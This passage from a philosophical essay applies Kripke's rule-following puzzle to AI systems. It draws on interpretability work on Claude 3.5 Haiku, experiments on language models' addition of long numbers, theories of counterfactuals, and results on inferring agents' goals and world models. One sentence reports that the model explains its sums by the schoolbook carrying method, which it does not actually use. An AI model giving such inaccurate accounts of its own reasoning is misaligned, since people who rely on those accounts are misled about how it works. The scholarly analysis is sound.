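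Learning theory offers a more technical reply. A learner can assume that every number in a sequence is positive and drop the assumption on meeting a negative one. It then settles the question with at most one change of mind, however long the sequence is. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, object that this method assumes the words keep the same meaning as the sequence grows, which is what the sceptic disputes.

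Appealing to simplicity does not answer the sceptic either. Simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact about whether Jones means plus or quus. Jones also seems to know that she means plus without comparing theories of her past behaviour. Lewis held that meaning depends partly on how natural the candidate meanings are, which would favour plus over quus. But the philosopher Paul Boghossian sees no notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions.

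One could also hold that meaning plus is a basic fact that nothing else explains. Kripke called this desperate because it leaves the state of meaning plus mysterious. Boghossian and several others defend versions of this view, and some of them think it was a mistake to demand an explanation in more basic terms. If Boghossian is right that such facts do not depend on any others, a complete description of a machine's circuits, outputs and training might not settle whether it means plus.

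### Dispositions

Jones has done few sums, but before anyone asked her about 68 + 57, it was already true that she would answer 125. Dispositional accounts identify what she means with facts like this. On the simplest version, Jones means plus because she is disposed to give the sum when asked for *x* + *y*. This rules out the original quus, but Kripke raised three objections.

Dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus to agree with plus for every pair of numbers that Jones could handle, and to give 5 for all other pairs. Her dispositions fit the new quus as well as they fit plus.

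Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also cover situations that will never occur. A fragile glass would break on Alpha Centauri, although nobody can get it there. Likewise, Jones would give the sum of two enormous numbers if her dispositions could take effect in such cases. Boghossian points out that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing physically, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't mean she now has the potential to become world champion.

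There is also more than one way to enlarge a finite system. An engineer could add a ninth digit to an eight-digit calculator so that it still gives sums, or so that it displays 5 for every sum that needs the extra digit. We would say that only the first version carries on as before, but we say so because we already assume the original calculator was adding.

The second objection is that people have dispositions to make mistakes. Suppose that Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 to 19 + 19. If he means whatever function matches his dispositions, his answer is correct. A defender of dispositions will reply that only his answers in good conditions count. Jared Warren (2020) developed this reply in detail. On his account, Jones means plus if she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations and the proportion of her other answers tends towards zero as she faces more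 questions. A situation is normal if nothing such as drink, exhaustion or mind-bending chemicals interferes with her thinking. This definition does not mention meaning, so the account does not seem circular.

Critics reply that even if a clear-headed Jones gives the sum, she might mean something like quus and be wrong every time it differs from plus. To exclude all the functions on which her answers would be errors, Warren would have to add that Jones means plus in normal situations, which would make the account circular. This is a strong objection to the idea that normal conditions guarantee correct answers. It is weaker against someone who stipulates that clear-headed answers fix meaning, but that person has to accept that Smith means an odd function if he forgets to carry even at his best.

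Finally, a disposition is a fact about what Jones will say, but Kripke held that meaning plus determines what she should say. If she wants to be faithful to what she meant, she should answer 125, even if she is tired and gives another answer. Dispositions are therefore a good answer to the predictive question, except in cases no one could work out, but some other fact is needed before any answer counts as a mistake.

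### The algorithm inside a machine

Kripke argued that the sceptical problem arises for machines as well as people, even though an engineer can open a machine and inspect its procedure for adding. Actual machines break. When gears slip or wires melt, the machine gives the wrong total, which counts as wrong because the designer built the machine to add. Another designer could have wanted a machine that gives exactly those outputs, melted wires included, and that machine would be working perfectly. The physical description of both machines would be the same. If someone appeals to the program instead of the hardware, the sceptic can ask what the symbols in the program mean.

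In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, computes sums such as 36 + 59. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable in the input. One group of features estimates the total. Another works like a lookup table for last digits, and includes a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. Together, the two groups lead to 95. The model does not carry digits from column to column as taught in school, although it describes that method when someone asks how it got the answer.

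This finding rules out one description of the procedure and helps with prediction. A table of all 100 pairs of last digits gives the right last digit for numbers of any length. But combining that digit with a rough estimate gives the right answer only if the estimate is within about 5 of the true total, which is far harder with 20-digit numbers than with two-digit ones. A model that relied on these two steps alone should therefore fail on sums of long numbers.

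It is much less clear that the finding shows what the model means by the plus sign. Many procedures compute the same function, and a child who has memorised that 6 and 9 make 15 is still adding. If Haiku gives a wrong total for a long sum, the circuit explains the output but not whether we should describe it as a mistake in addition or as the correct value of another function. The designers' purpose would settle this in Kripke's example of the machine, but no designer wrote the procedure that a trained network uses.

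### Biological function and the frog

Parts of living things can malfunction even though nobody designed them. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts spread by pumping. Teleological theories of content, or teleosemantics, apply this idea to minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories hold that what a state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it, and most proponents take a function to be what something was selected for. A state can then misrepresent, much as a heart can fail. A later edition of the entry adds that proponents regard norms about what a part is supposed to do as descriptive. A part is supposed to do something only in the sense in which a heart is supposed to pump.

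Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, used biological function to answer Kripke. On this account, someone follows a rule when they have the purpose of conforming to it, and an action is right if it fits that purpose. The course handout *Response to Kripke* (2020) reconstructs the argument that some purposes must exist without anyone representing them, because acting on a representation is itself purposeful and would need a further purpose behind it. Millikan stops the regress with purposes that come from natural selection.

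Millikan's example is the male hoverfly, which chases passing females. To intercept one, he has to turn through an angle that depends on how fast her image moves across his eye. His ancestors caught females because they followed this rule, so his purpose is to conform to it, including at speeds that no hoverfly has yet met. One can invent a "quoverfly" rule that prescribes a different turn at those speeds, but Millikan replies that conforming to the invented rule does not explain the ancestors' success. Evolution did not select anyone for adding, so for "plus" she derives a learner's purposes from the functions of the mechanisms people learn with.

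This explains mistakes better than dispositions do, because something can have a purpose and fail at it any number of times. It is less convincing as an answer to the sceptic. The two hoverfly rules prescribe the same turns in every past chase, and the ancestors conformed to both. Anyone who says that only the ordinary rule explains their success is choosing the explanation without an unnecessary extra clause. That preference is sensible, and scientists share it, but it relies on a standard of simplicity that does not come from the history.

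A more ordinary form of the problem arises with frogs, which snap at flies but also at pellets sent past their eyes. Most people would say that a frog that snaps at a pellet has mistaken it for a fly. Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem is that flies and pellets both cause the same state in the frog, so a theory that relies only on causes gives us no reason to say that the state means "fly" rather than "fly or pellet". If it means "fly or pellet", the frog has made no mistake.

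Selection history appears to solve this, since eating flies helped the frog's ancestors survive and eating pellets did not. But Fodor objected that in the ancestors' ponds, the small, dark, moving things were nearly always flies. A mechanism for catching flies would have fed them no better than one for catching small, dark, moving things, and biologists can describe its evolution either way. If the frog's state means "small, dark, moving thing", it represents a pellet accurately, even though snapping at the pellet gets the frog no food.

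Defenders of teleosemantics have tried to choose between the candidates by looking at different stages of the process. Millikan asks what the systems that use the frog's signal needed in order to work, and concludes that the signal represents food. Karen Neander asked what the detector was selected to respond to, and concluded that the signal represents something small, dark and moving. Both properties contributed to the ancestors' success, because the look of the fly triggered the snap and the food nourished them. History therefore determines a content only together with a principle about which contribution matters.

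*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes the same difficulty for neurons that respond to small moving targets, whose activity might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. The paper considers it a defect in a theory to allow several contents where science and common sense recognise only one. Bergman (2024) argues instead that teleosemantics can accept some indeterminacy, and tries to work out how much. Accepting it seems reasonable for frogs, since nothing in a frog's life depends on whether its state means "fly" or "food", but would be harder for the word "plus".

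The frog's case would be easier if pellets had been common in the ancestral ponds. Frogs that could tell them from flies would have eaten better, and their history would have supported "fly" over "small, dark, moving thing". When two properties always occurred together, we can only ask which one would have mattered in circumstances that never arose, where one occurred without the other.

### What an AI system's "high risk" refers to

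Training resembles selection in that it keeps whatever changes improve the score. The wolf classifier's training rewarded detecting wolves and detecting snow equally. This is a cleaner version of the frog's problem, because every wolf in the training photographs appeared with snow, whereas frogs must have missed a few flies against a dark background.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) give an account of meaning for AI systems that starts from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on its users' surroundings and history. Kripke himself defended such a view of names and of words like "gold" in the 1970s. Once people have used samples of a metal to fix what "gold" refers to, later speakers refer to that metal even if they know little about it and often misidentify it. Cappelen and Dever's main example is SmartCredit, a program that assesses loan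 applicants and classifies some as "high risk".

In people, anchoring usually involves intentions and acts of naming. Cappelen and Dever argue that these are specific to humans and that something more abstract could serve the same function. Training can anchor SmartCredit's output to the property of being high risk, because examples of high-risk borrowers shaped how the program produces that output. SmartCredit can then be wrong about an applicant, even if it always responds to the same pattern of data and no engineer can identify that pattern.

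By this reasoning, the wolf classifier's output "wolf" refers to wolves, and the classifier misrepresents a husky on snow as a wolf. But Cappelen and Dever recognise that the training examples could anchor an output to something else. Someone could argue that they anchored "wolf" to snow, since the snow in the pictures shaped the classifier. SmartCredit's labels might record who missed payments within a year, which is not quite the same as being high risk. The intentions of the people who wrote the labels could decide between these interpretations, but then the training examples no longer settle the matter by themselves. Some philosophers accept this and derive an AI system's functions partly from the intentions of its designers and users.

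Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that whatever fixes meaning in AI systems will be to some extent alien, so theories built for people may need more than small changes. Either way, an externalist account does little to help predict a system's behavior, because the wolf classifier relies on snow regardless of what its output refers to.

### A community that corrects its members

Kripke's proposal on Wittgenstein's behalf gives up the search for a fact about Jones and instead describes when people are entitled to say that she means plus. They may say so if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones, and if her wrong answers look like miscalculations rather than something as bizarre as 5 for 68 + 57. This way of talking is useful because, for example, someone who wants to buy five apples needs a grocer who counts the way other people do. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's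 Rule Following* (2026) summarizes Kripke's reading as replacing a private mental fact with public practice, agreement and shared standards of correction.

The proposal explains why Smith's 28 is a mistake, since other people would correct it. But the community has also done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can suggest that the whole community means quus for numbers nobody has ever added. Saying that Kripke was only describing when people make claims about meaning doesn't help, because "agrees in enough cases" is itself a standard that people follow or break. Boghossian and others argue that a philosopher who denies all facts about following rules can't appeal to it.

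An ordinary calculator already agrees with us on simple sums, so the community answer sets an easy test if it requires only agreement. A stricter reading also requires the machine to take part in the practice, which includes accepting corrections and treating its earlier output as an error. Nunes and Antunes (2024) take a view of this kind in *Machines of Meaning*. They define a symbol as the rendering of a social norm, and argue that a machine would have to learn what symbols mean by interacting with other users and encountering situations in which the symbols matter to its goals.

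Barman and colleagues point out that people in an ongoing practice hold a speaker to a rule, whereas researchers testing a model compare it only with a benchmark, a fixed record of judgements about a fixed set of cases. The contrast is less sharp for models in daily use, since users object to wrong answers and companies retrain the models. But the company decides which objections count, and the model that learns from them is often a successor. Barman and colleagues also note that a practice determines which continuation is correct but does not show what ability produces it.

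### Sums longer than the training sums

They apply Kripke's argument to language models by treating the training data as Jones's past sums. They argue that good performance on finitely many examples does not establish that a model has learned the rule, even if the model also performs well on a further finite set of unfamiliar examples. They then test how far models extend addition in practice.

They took six language models that had already learned from a large body of text and trained each one further, or fine-tuned it, on 50,000 sums with numbers up to a maximum length. They then tested the models on longer numbers, counting an answer as correct only if every digit was right. They also trained versions with a bias towards treating numbers as numbers. In the three smallest models, the bias came from a separate component that received the digits sorted into columns and wrote the answer from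 right to left. In the others, it came from extra information about each number, added to the ordinary text, and from training targets such as the pattern of carries.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Fine-tuning alone: trained lengths / 1–2 digits longer / 3–4 digits longer | With the added bias: same three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% / 0% / 0% | 99.5% / 58.3% / 1.4% |
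| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 59.0% / 1.5% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% / 15.9% / 0% | 99.3% / 59.3% / 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% / 0.1% / 0% | 97.7% / 26.7% / 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% / 0% / 0% | 98.5% / 73.4% / 10.4% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% / 13.6% / 2.3% | 99.1% / 33.6% / 8.2% |

GPT-2 small and OPT-125M never learned the short sums well without help, so their failure on longer sums is weak evidence about extending a rule. The other four models are better evidence, and their accuracy drops steeply within one or two digits of the training length. With the biases, the drop came at longer lengths but still occurred.

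Abacus, a set of coordinates that mark each digit's column, helped more than any other change on the longest sums. It raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 0% to 34.2% on numbers three or four digits longer than those in training. Abacus contains no instructions for carrying or adding a column. Barman and colleagues take the result as support for their view that something beyond the examples determines how a model extends them, and they acknowledge that it also shows that such networks can do longer addition.

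They then trained a simple program to read the last digit of the sum from Llama-3.2-1B's internal state. The program was right 12.7% of the time when the model had ordinary fine-tuning, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and 84.8% of the time when the model was trained with the added bias. Yet the model trained with the bias scored only 0.1% on sums three or four digits longer than those it was trained on, so a useful representation of short sums was not enough for long ones.

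Stating the rule in words did not remove the drop either. In a different task, the experimenters asked Llama-3.1-70B whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive, and told it to assume "true" and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. The instruction helped on short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. Training small networks to write out each step further extended the range of lengths they could handle, but did not eliminate the collapse.

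### Forming a function and applying it

A model could fail at a task because it has not found the right function, or because it has found it and can't calculate with it. To separate these, Barman and colleagues took 214 school word problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection, and paired each with a new problem that has the same structure. In one pair, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In the other, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, uses 89 and 53 of them, and sells the rest for $17 each. The function for both is

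*f*(*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) = (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*.

The experimenters asked each model to solve the new problem directly, to write a function for the old problem, and to apply that function to the new quantities. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored almost the same when they solved the problems directly, at 91.6% and 90.2%, but they scored 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to write a function and apply it. An ordinary test, which asks only for direct solutions, would not have shown most of that difference.

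Larger quantities made the arithmetic harder without changing the function. When the largest quantity in each problem had 13 digits, Qwen3-32B's score for applying its function fell from 86.9% to 43.5%. On the 191 problems for which it had written the correct function, its number of right answers fell from 181 to 90. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote the correct function more than 85% of the time. OLMo-2-32B wrote the correct function about 78% of the time but got no answers right.

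These models failed mainly at calculating, and they could write a correct formula and still apply it incorrectly. Writing the formula does not seem to have helped much. With the large numbers, Qwen3-32B scored 45.3% when it received the quantities already matched to their roles and solved the problem directly, slightly more than when it used its own function. The ten models in this test had at most 70 billion parameters, the Qwen models ran without their step-by-step reasoning mode, and none could use a calculator, so the scores are a poor guide to what the leading systems of 2026 can do. Barman and colleagues also caution that the original problems may have been in the training data.

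### A different rule, or the right rule badly applied

Barman and colleagues interpret the steep drop as a sign that the models learned regularities tied to the training lengths. They argue that a system that had the rule should extend it or get worse gradually, as memory or precision ran out. Arithmetic supports part of this. If Qwen3-0.6B got 76% of 20-digit sums right and its errors were independent slips, it would get about 98.6% of columns right and about 74% of 22-digit sums right. It got none of the 21- and 22-digit sums right, so occasional slips can't explain the drop.

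But a system can also fail abruptly while applying the right rule. Someone who can add will get nearly every long sum wrong if the page is too narrow to keep the columns aligned. The Abacus result suggests that a similar problem partly caused the model's failures, since a change that only helped it keep track of columns corrected a third of the longest sums. Barman and colleagues concede that their tests do not distinguish failures to read longer numbers from failures to add them.

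In a further experiment, models received a complete procedure for adding column by column and had to write out every intermediate state. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers. At five digits, only 24 of its 90 correct totals came with a correct record of the steps. Across all lengths, it removed digits from the inputs almost perfectly, but its carries were right only 49.4% of the time, no better than always writing the same carry. Only 28 of its 594 correct totals matched the result of its own recorded steps. This is good evidence that the model reached its correct totals by some other route, though not that this route computes a function other than plus.

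Perfect accuracy would not have answered Kripke's sceptic either. A model that added million-digit numbers without error would still fit a version of quus that differs from plus only for longer numbers. The collapse therefore does not confirm Kripke's argument, which applies just as much to people who extend addition with no trouble. Barman and colleagues propose that models need abstraction, the ability to replace particular numbers with variables, and recursion, the ability to apply a procedure repeatedly to its own results. These abilities might well improve accuracy, but the sceptic can give a quus-like reading of "repeat" as easily as of "count".

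Whether the wrong totals are errors depends on which fact sets the standard. If it is the purpose of the training or the practice of people who add, the standard is plus, and the models apply it badly to long numbers. If it is the models' dispositions alone, each model computes some other function and never makes a mistake, because some function always matches a deterministic program's outputs exactly. Plus is the more useful standard, but purpose and practice would set it for any model trained to add, however it worked inside. We could learn more about a particular model by repairing it. If engineers changed only how it kept track of columns and the long sums then came out right, there would be good reason to say that it could already add and had failed because it lost track of the columns. The Abacus experiment doesn't show this, because the rest of the model was trained along with the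 new coordinates and may have learned a different way to add.

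## The unstruck match: what makes a claim about counterfactual beliefs true

Jones's disposition to answer 125 is a fact about what she would do if someone asked her for 68 + 57. Philosophers call claims about what would happen in other circumstances counterfactuals. The name is slightly misleading because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the circumstances may turn out to be actual. For example, a historian can argue that if there had been intensive agriculture in the Americas before Columbus, it would have changed the environment in certain ways, then point out that many watersheds show exactly those changes.

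Anyone who uses dispositions or counterfactual beliefs to settle which concept a system has needs some counterfactuals to be true and others false. It is hard to say what makes a counterfactual true or false.

### Which facts to keep

Goodman (1947), in *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals*, considered a match that nobody strikes. It seems true that the match would have lit if someone had struck it. Striking alone is not enough, since the match must also be dry and have oxygen around it. So the claim seems to mean that the striking, the laws of nature and some facts about the actual situation together imply that the match lights.

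But not every fact can stay. The match did not light, and someone who keeps that fact and gives up the dryness can use the same laws to reach a different conclusion:

- struck, dry, oxygen present: so it lights
- struck, did not light, oxygen present: so it was not dry

Both inferences are valid, yet nobody thinks that the match would have been wet if someone had struck it. Goodman called a fact cotenable with the striking if it would still have held had someone struck the match. The match's dryness is cotenable, but its failure to light is not. We need to know which facts are cotenable to tell whether a counterfactual is true, but a claim about cotenability is itself a counterfactual. Goodman saw no way out of this circle.

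Keeping only the facts from before the striking works for the match, but in other cases people keep some later facts too. Someone who declines to bet on heads and then sees the coin land heads will say that she would have won if she had bet.

### The nearest world

Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 replaced the list of facts with a comparison between possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have been. Roughly, "if A were so, C would be so" is true if C holds in the worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. Stalnaker assumed a single most similar world, while Lewis allowed ties. If nobody tosses a fair coin, the most similar worlds in which someone does may include some where it lands heads and some where it lands tails. Lewis then counts "it would have landed heads" as false, while on Stalnaker's later view it is neither true nor false. The same question arises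 for a language model that picks its words partly at random.

Everyday similarity gives bad results. Kit Fine objected in 1975 that if Richard Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war, although a world in which the signal fizzled out would look much more like ours. Lewis answered in 1979 with a ranking of what matters for similarity:

1. avoid large, widespread violations of the actual laws of nature
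2. make the region of space and time that matches ours perfectly as large as possible
3. avoid even small, local violations of law
4. give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts

In the nearest world where someone strikes the match, history is the same as ours until shortly before the strike. A tiny violation of the laws of nature then leads the person to strike it, and the laws hold from then on. The match lights because it was dry a moment earlier, and making it wet would take a second violation or an earlier departure from our history. Lewis chose this way of ranking worlds by nearness because it gives the verdicts people already accept. It extends those verdicts to new cases, but it gives someone who rejects them no reason to think they are right.

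### Hot, rainy and windy

A simpler way to measure similarity is to count how many basic facts differ. An example David Miller published in 1974 shows how much this count depends on which facts are chosen as basic. Suppose today is hot, rainy and windy. Miller called weather Minnesotan if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and Arizonan if it is both hot and windy or neither. We can therefore also describe today as hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan.

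Each set of words can describe any weather that the other can. "Rainy", for example, means "hot and Minnesotan, or neither". There are four kinds of weather in which it is not hot, and each differs from today's in the following number of basic facts:

| Weather | Changes in hot, rainy, windy | Changes in hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| cool, rainy, windy | 1 | 3 |
| cool, rainy, still | 2 | 2 |
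| cool, dry, windy | 2 | 2 |
| cool, dry, still | 3 | 1 |

If we measure nearness by counting changed facts, "if it were not hot, it would still be rainy" is true in the first vocabulary but false in the second, where the nearest cool weather is dry and still. Miller used the same arithmetic to ask which of two false theories is closer to the truth, but he did not apply it to counterfactuals.

### Laws and interventions

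Lewis's ranking avoids part of this problem because it does not count facts. If two stretches of history match perfectly in one vocabulary, they also match perfectly in the other. Laws also help, because if the rain came from a thunderstorm that needed the heat, a cool day would have been dry whichever words the speaker uses.

The difficulty returns if no law connects heat with rain. One small violation of law could push away the warm air and leave the clouds, and another could push away both. We need a measure of size to say which violation is smaller, and on a natural measure, "rainy" would presumably be more basic than "Minnesotan". Lewis's natural properties could supply such a measure, but they raise the same difficulties here as in the case of grue.

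Judea Pearl's causal models do without a ranking of worlds. In a structural causal model, a function determines each variable from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model:

*v* = *f*ᵥ(direct causes of *V*, background factors)

An arrow on a graph leads from each direct cause to its effect. The intervention do(*X* = *x*) removes the function for *X*, sets *X* to *x*, and leaves the other functions unchanged. Suppose the match lights exactly when it is struck, dry and surrounded by oxygen. Then do(struck = yes) changes whether it lights but not whether it is dry. This also explains the bet, since the coin's landing was not an effect of the decision to decline. We avoid Goodman's circle if we already know what causes what.

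On a graph of today's weather with no arrows between heat, rain and wind, do(hot = no) leaves the rain as it was. A similar graph for hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, again with no arrows, implies that a cooler day would have been dry. A defender of interventions can reply that an experiment would show this second graph to be false. If an experimenter cools the air and the rain continues, the weather stops being Minnesotan, so the graph needs an arrow from "hot" to "Minnesotan". With that arrow, it gives the ordinary answer that a cooler day would still have been rainy. Being able to correct the graph by experiment is an advantage over counting changes.

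But the experiment counts only if the cooling changed nothing else directly. Suppose one machine cools the air and leaves the clouds and wind alone, while a second cools the air and removes both. In the ordinary vocabulary, only the first machine changes heat and no other variable. In Miller's vocabulary, the first machine changes all three variables, and the second changes only heat. Speakers of the two vocabularies can agree about what each machine does to the weather and still disagree about which one carries out do(hot = no).

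A causal graph therefore presupposes a choice of variables. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) take the set of variables as given, and mention altering that set as an example of a change that interventions do not naturally represent. People may have good practical reasons to prefer variables they can change with the tools they have, but a system with other means of acting on the world might have equally good reasons to prefer other variables.

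### Three readings of "what it would believe"

The phrase "what it would believe if *A* were so" has at least three readings when applied to a learned system. Suppose a company uses a language model to check its accounts, and someone asks whether the model would think the accounts looked normal if the director were stealing.

One reading concerns the model's conditional credence, the probability that it now gives to one claim on the supposition that another is true. For claims *A* and *B*, this is

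*P*(*B* | *A*) = *P*(*A* and *B*) / *P*(*A*).

The model might give a probability of 0.9 to the accounts looking normal if the director is stealing, because careful thieves cover their tracks.

Another reading is about what the model would output if someone showed it the case. Given records that make the director's thefts obvious, it might put the probability near zero. This is consistent with its conditional credence, because the records contain more information than the supposition alone that the director is stealing. The philosopher Richmond Thomason noticed the same thing in people. A man can believe that if his partner is deceiving him, he will never know it, yet he would know if he found proof.

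A third reading concerns what the model would have believed after different training. If engineers had trained it on fraud trial records, it might have learned that thieves are careless and assigned a probability of 0.3 to the accounts looking normal. The answers 0.9, near zero and 0.3 can all be correct for the same model.

The output is usually the easiest of these to check. An engineer can copy the model, give it the records and see what it does, without deciding which possible world is nearest. But this works only for an exact input. The condition "if someone showed it evidence of theft" covers many possible inputs, and the model may respond differently to some of them.

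Conditional credence is a better guide to the model's present view, but a network may not store its credences anywhere engineers can read them. Engineers can ask the model for a probability, but its answer is another output. A claim about what the model would believe after different training raises Goodman's question again, because someone has to decide whether to keep the same starting parameters, the order of the examples and all the examples about other subjects. The retrained model has different parameters, so its beliefs are better evidence of why the original holds a belief than of which belief it holds.

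### One policy, many goals

Even knowing what an agent would do in every situation may not reveal its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows a person's entire policy, a function π from situations to actions. The observer can already predict every action, and so would learn nothing more by watching.

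They explain the policy with a reward function *R*, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner covers all the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the policy if

*p*(*R*) = π.

For example, suppose that a man sets his alarm for seven every night, and every morning he turns it off and sleeps until nine. All the following pairs produce exactly that behaviour:

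| What he values | How he plans |
|---|---|
| Getting up early | Sensibly at night, but he gives in to tiredness at seven |
| Nothing | He sets the alarm and sleeps on, whatever he values |
| Setting alarms at night and sleeping on at seven | He always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Leaving the alarm off at night and getting up at seven | He always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
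| Not getting up early | He reverses what he values, then plans as in the first row |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. So whatever someone does to help the man, some reward function compatible with his behaviour makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

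An obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length of its shortest program. Any compatible pair already contains the policy, since a short program can apply the planner to the reward. Another short program can then turn the policy into the pair on which the man values nothing. So if (*p*, *R*) is any compatible pair, π̂ is the planner that always produces π, and *c* is the length of those extra steps,

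*K*(π̂, 0) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*.

The same argument works for the pairs in the third and fourth rows, so a sensible explanation can never be much simpler than these odd ones. It is also about as simple as its opposite, because reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back takes only a few more symbols.

As with grue, the answer depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable programming language, one in which the extra steps are short.

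They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the odd ones. It would have to include the exact strength of every human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which decisions are mistakes. These are good reasons to expect a long description, but the practical problem would remain without them, because simplicity can't be used to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

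The rows of the table differ in some of their implications. If a doctor cured the man's morning tiredness, the first row suggests that he would get up at seven, and the third suggests that he would sleep on. But if the policy already covers what he would do after the cure, we can extend the third row's reward function to fit that behavior too. To test the first row, we have to assume that the cure improves his planning without changing his values, an assumption that the policy does not supply.

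Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about one another's goals must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. They also consider looking inside the agent. Their example is a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and decides to call. She may want Bob's money and be judging her odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think from his confident play that he has an even better hand. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation. If Alice were a program, an engineer could check whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this works only if the program's variables stand for what their names suggest, and Kripke's sceptic raised the same question about what the symbols in an adding machine stand for.

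### What a robust agent must have learned

Beliefs are easier to recover from behaviour if an observer already knows the goal. Richens and Everitt prove that any agent that adapts well to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. An agent adapts well if it chooses nearly the best policy after an intervention, knowing which intervention took place but getting no new training. They measure the agent's regret, δ, which is the expected utility of the best policy minus that of the agent's own.

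A simplified case shows how behaviour can reveal beliefs. A forecaster bets on whether it will rain and wants only to be right. With probability *q*, engineers will make it rain. Otherwise the weather takes its normal course, and the forecaster gives rain a probability *r*. The forecaster should bet on rain when

*q* + (1 − *q*)*r* > ½.

If the forecaster starts betting on rain once *q* goes above 0.375, then *r* must be 0.2, although nobody asked the forecaster for it. An observer can repeat the test with the wind set to different strengths. If the switching point moves, the forecaster must be treating wind as a cause of rain. Richens and Everitt similarly use mixtures of interventions to recover the whole causal graph and its probabilities, except in some finely balanced cases. When the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to δ, and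 weak causal links may be missing.

The result concerns the information in the agent's policy, so it doesn't show that any part of the agent looks like a graph. The proofs assume that the agent's decision does not change the environment on which its utility depends. This is true of classifying photographs but not of moving around a map to visit spheres. The proofs also assume that the agent performs well after every intervention of a certain kind on every relevant variable. The wolf classifier fails after a single change of background, so the theorem does not imply that it has learned what causes what in its photographs.

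The theorem also assumes that the agent's utility function is known. Leonard Savage's earlier theorem recovers both beliefs and utilities, as *General agents contain world models* (2025) explains, but only for agents whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality. The man with the alarm clock may not satisfy them, and an observer who insists that he does will conclude that he wants to sleep until nine. The same paper shows that even optimal behaviour can leave beliefs undetermined, because an agent that cares only about immediate results need not learn how its actions change the environment.

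### Predictions from the training record alone

In practice, nobody sees what an agent would do after every possible intervention. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer can predict from the agent's behaviour in its original environment. They assume that the agent uses a causal model to maximise expected utility, and that the observer can see this utility. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that it has correct beliefs about what each decision does in the original environment.

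In their main example, a medical program chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level called *Z* = 1. The program has learned exactly how well each treatment works in ordinary patients. There are five equally common types of patient, which neither the program nor the doctors can tell apart. The program might have either of two models, A and B:

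| Patient type | Ordinary blood pressure | Recovers in training, with treatment 0 / 1 | Recovers with the second drug, model A, 0 / 1 | Recovers with the second drug, model B, 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Z* = 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | *Z* = 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | *Z* = 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | *Z* = 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
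| 5 | *Z* = 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share who recover | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Both models fit the training record perfectly. They differ only for patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was never at *Z* = 1 in training. With model A, the program would choose treatment 1 for patients on the second drug, and with model B it would choose treatment 0.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision. Let Δ be the expected utility that the agent sees in decision *d* minus the expected utility it sees in *d*\*. If the agent has no other information about the patient and the outcome *Y* is 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, the lowest value of Δ that fits the record is

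*P*_d(*Z* = 1, *Y* = 1) − *P*_d\*(*Z* = 1, *Y* = 1) − [1 − *P*_d\*(*Z* = 1)].

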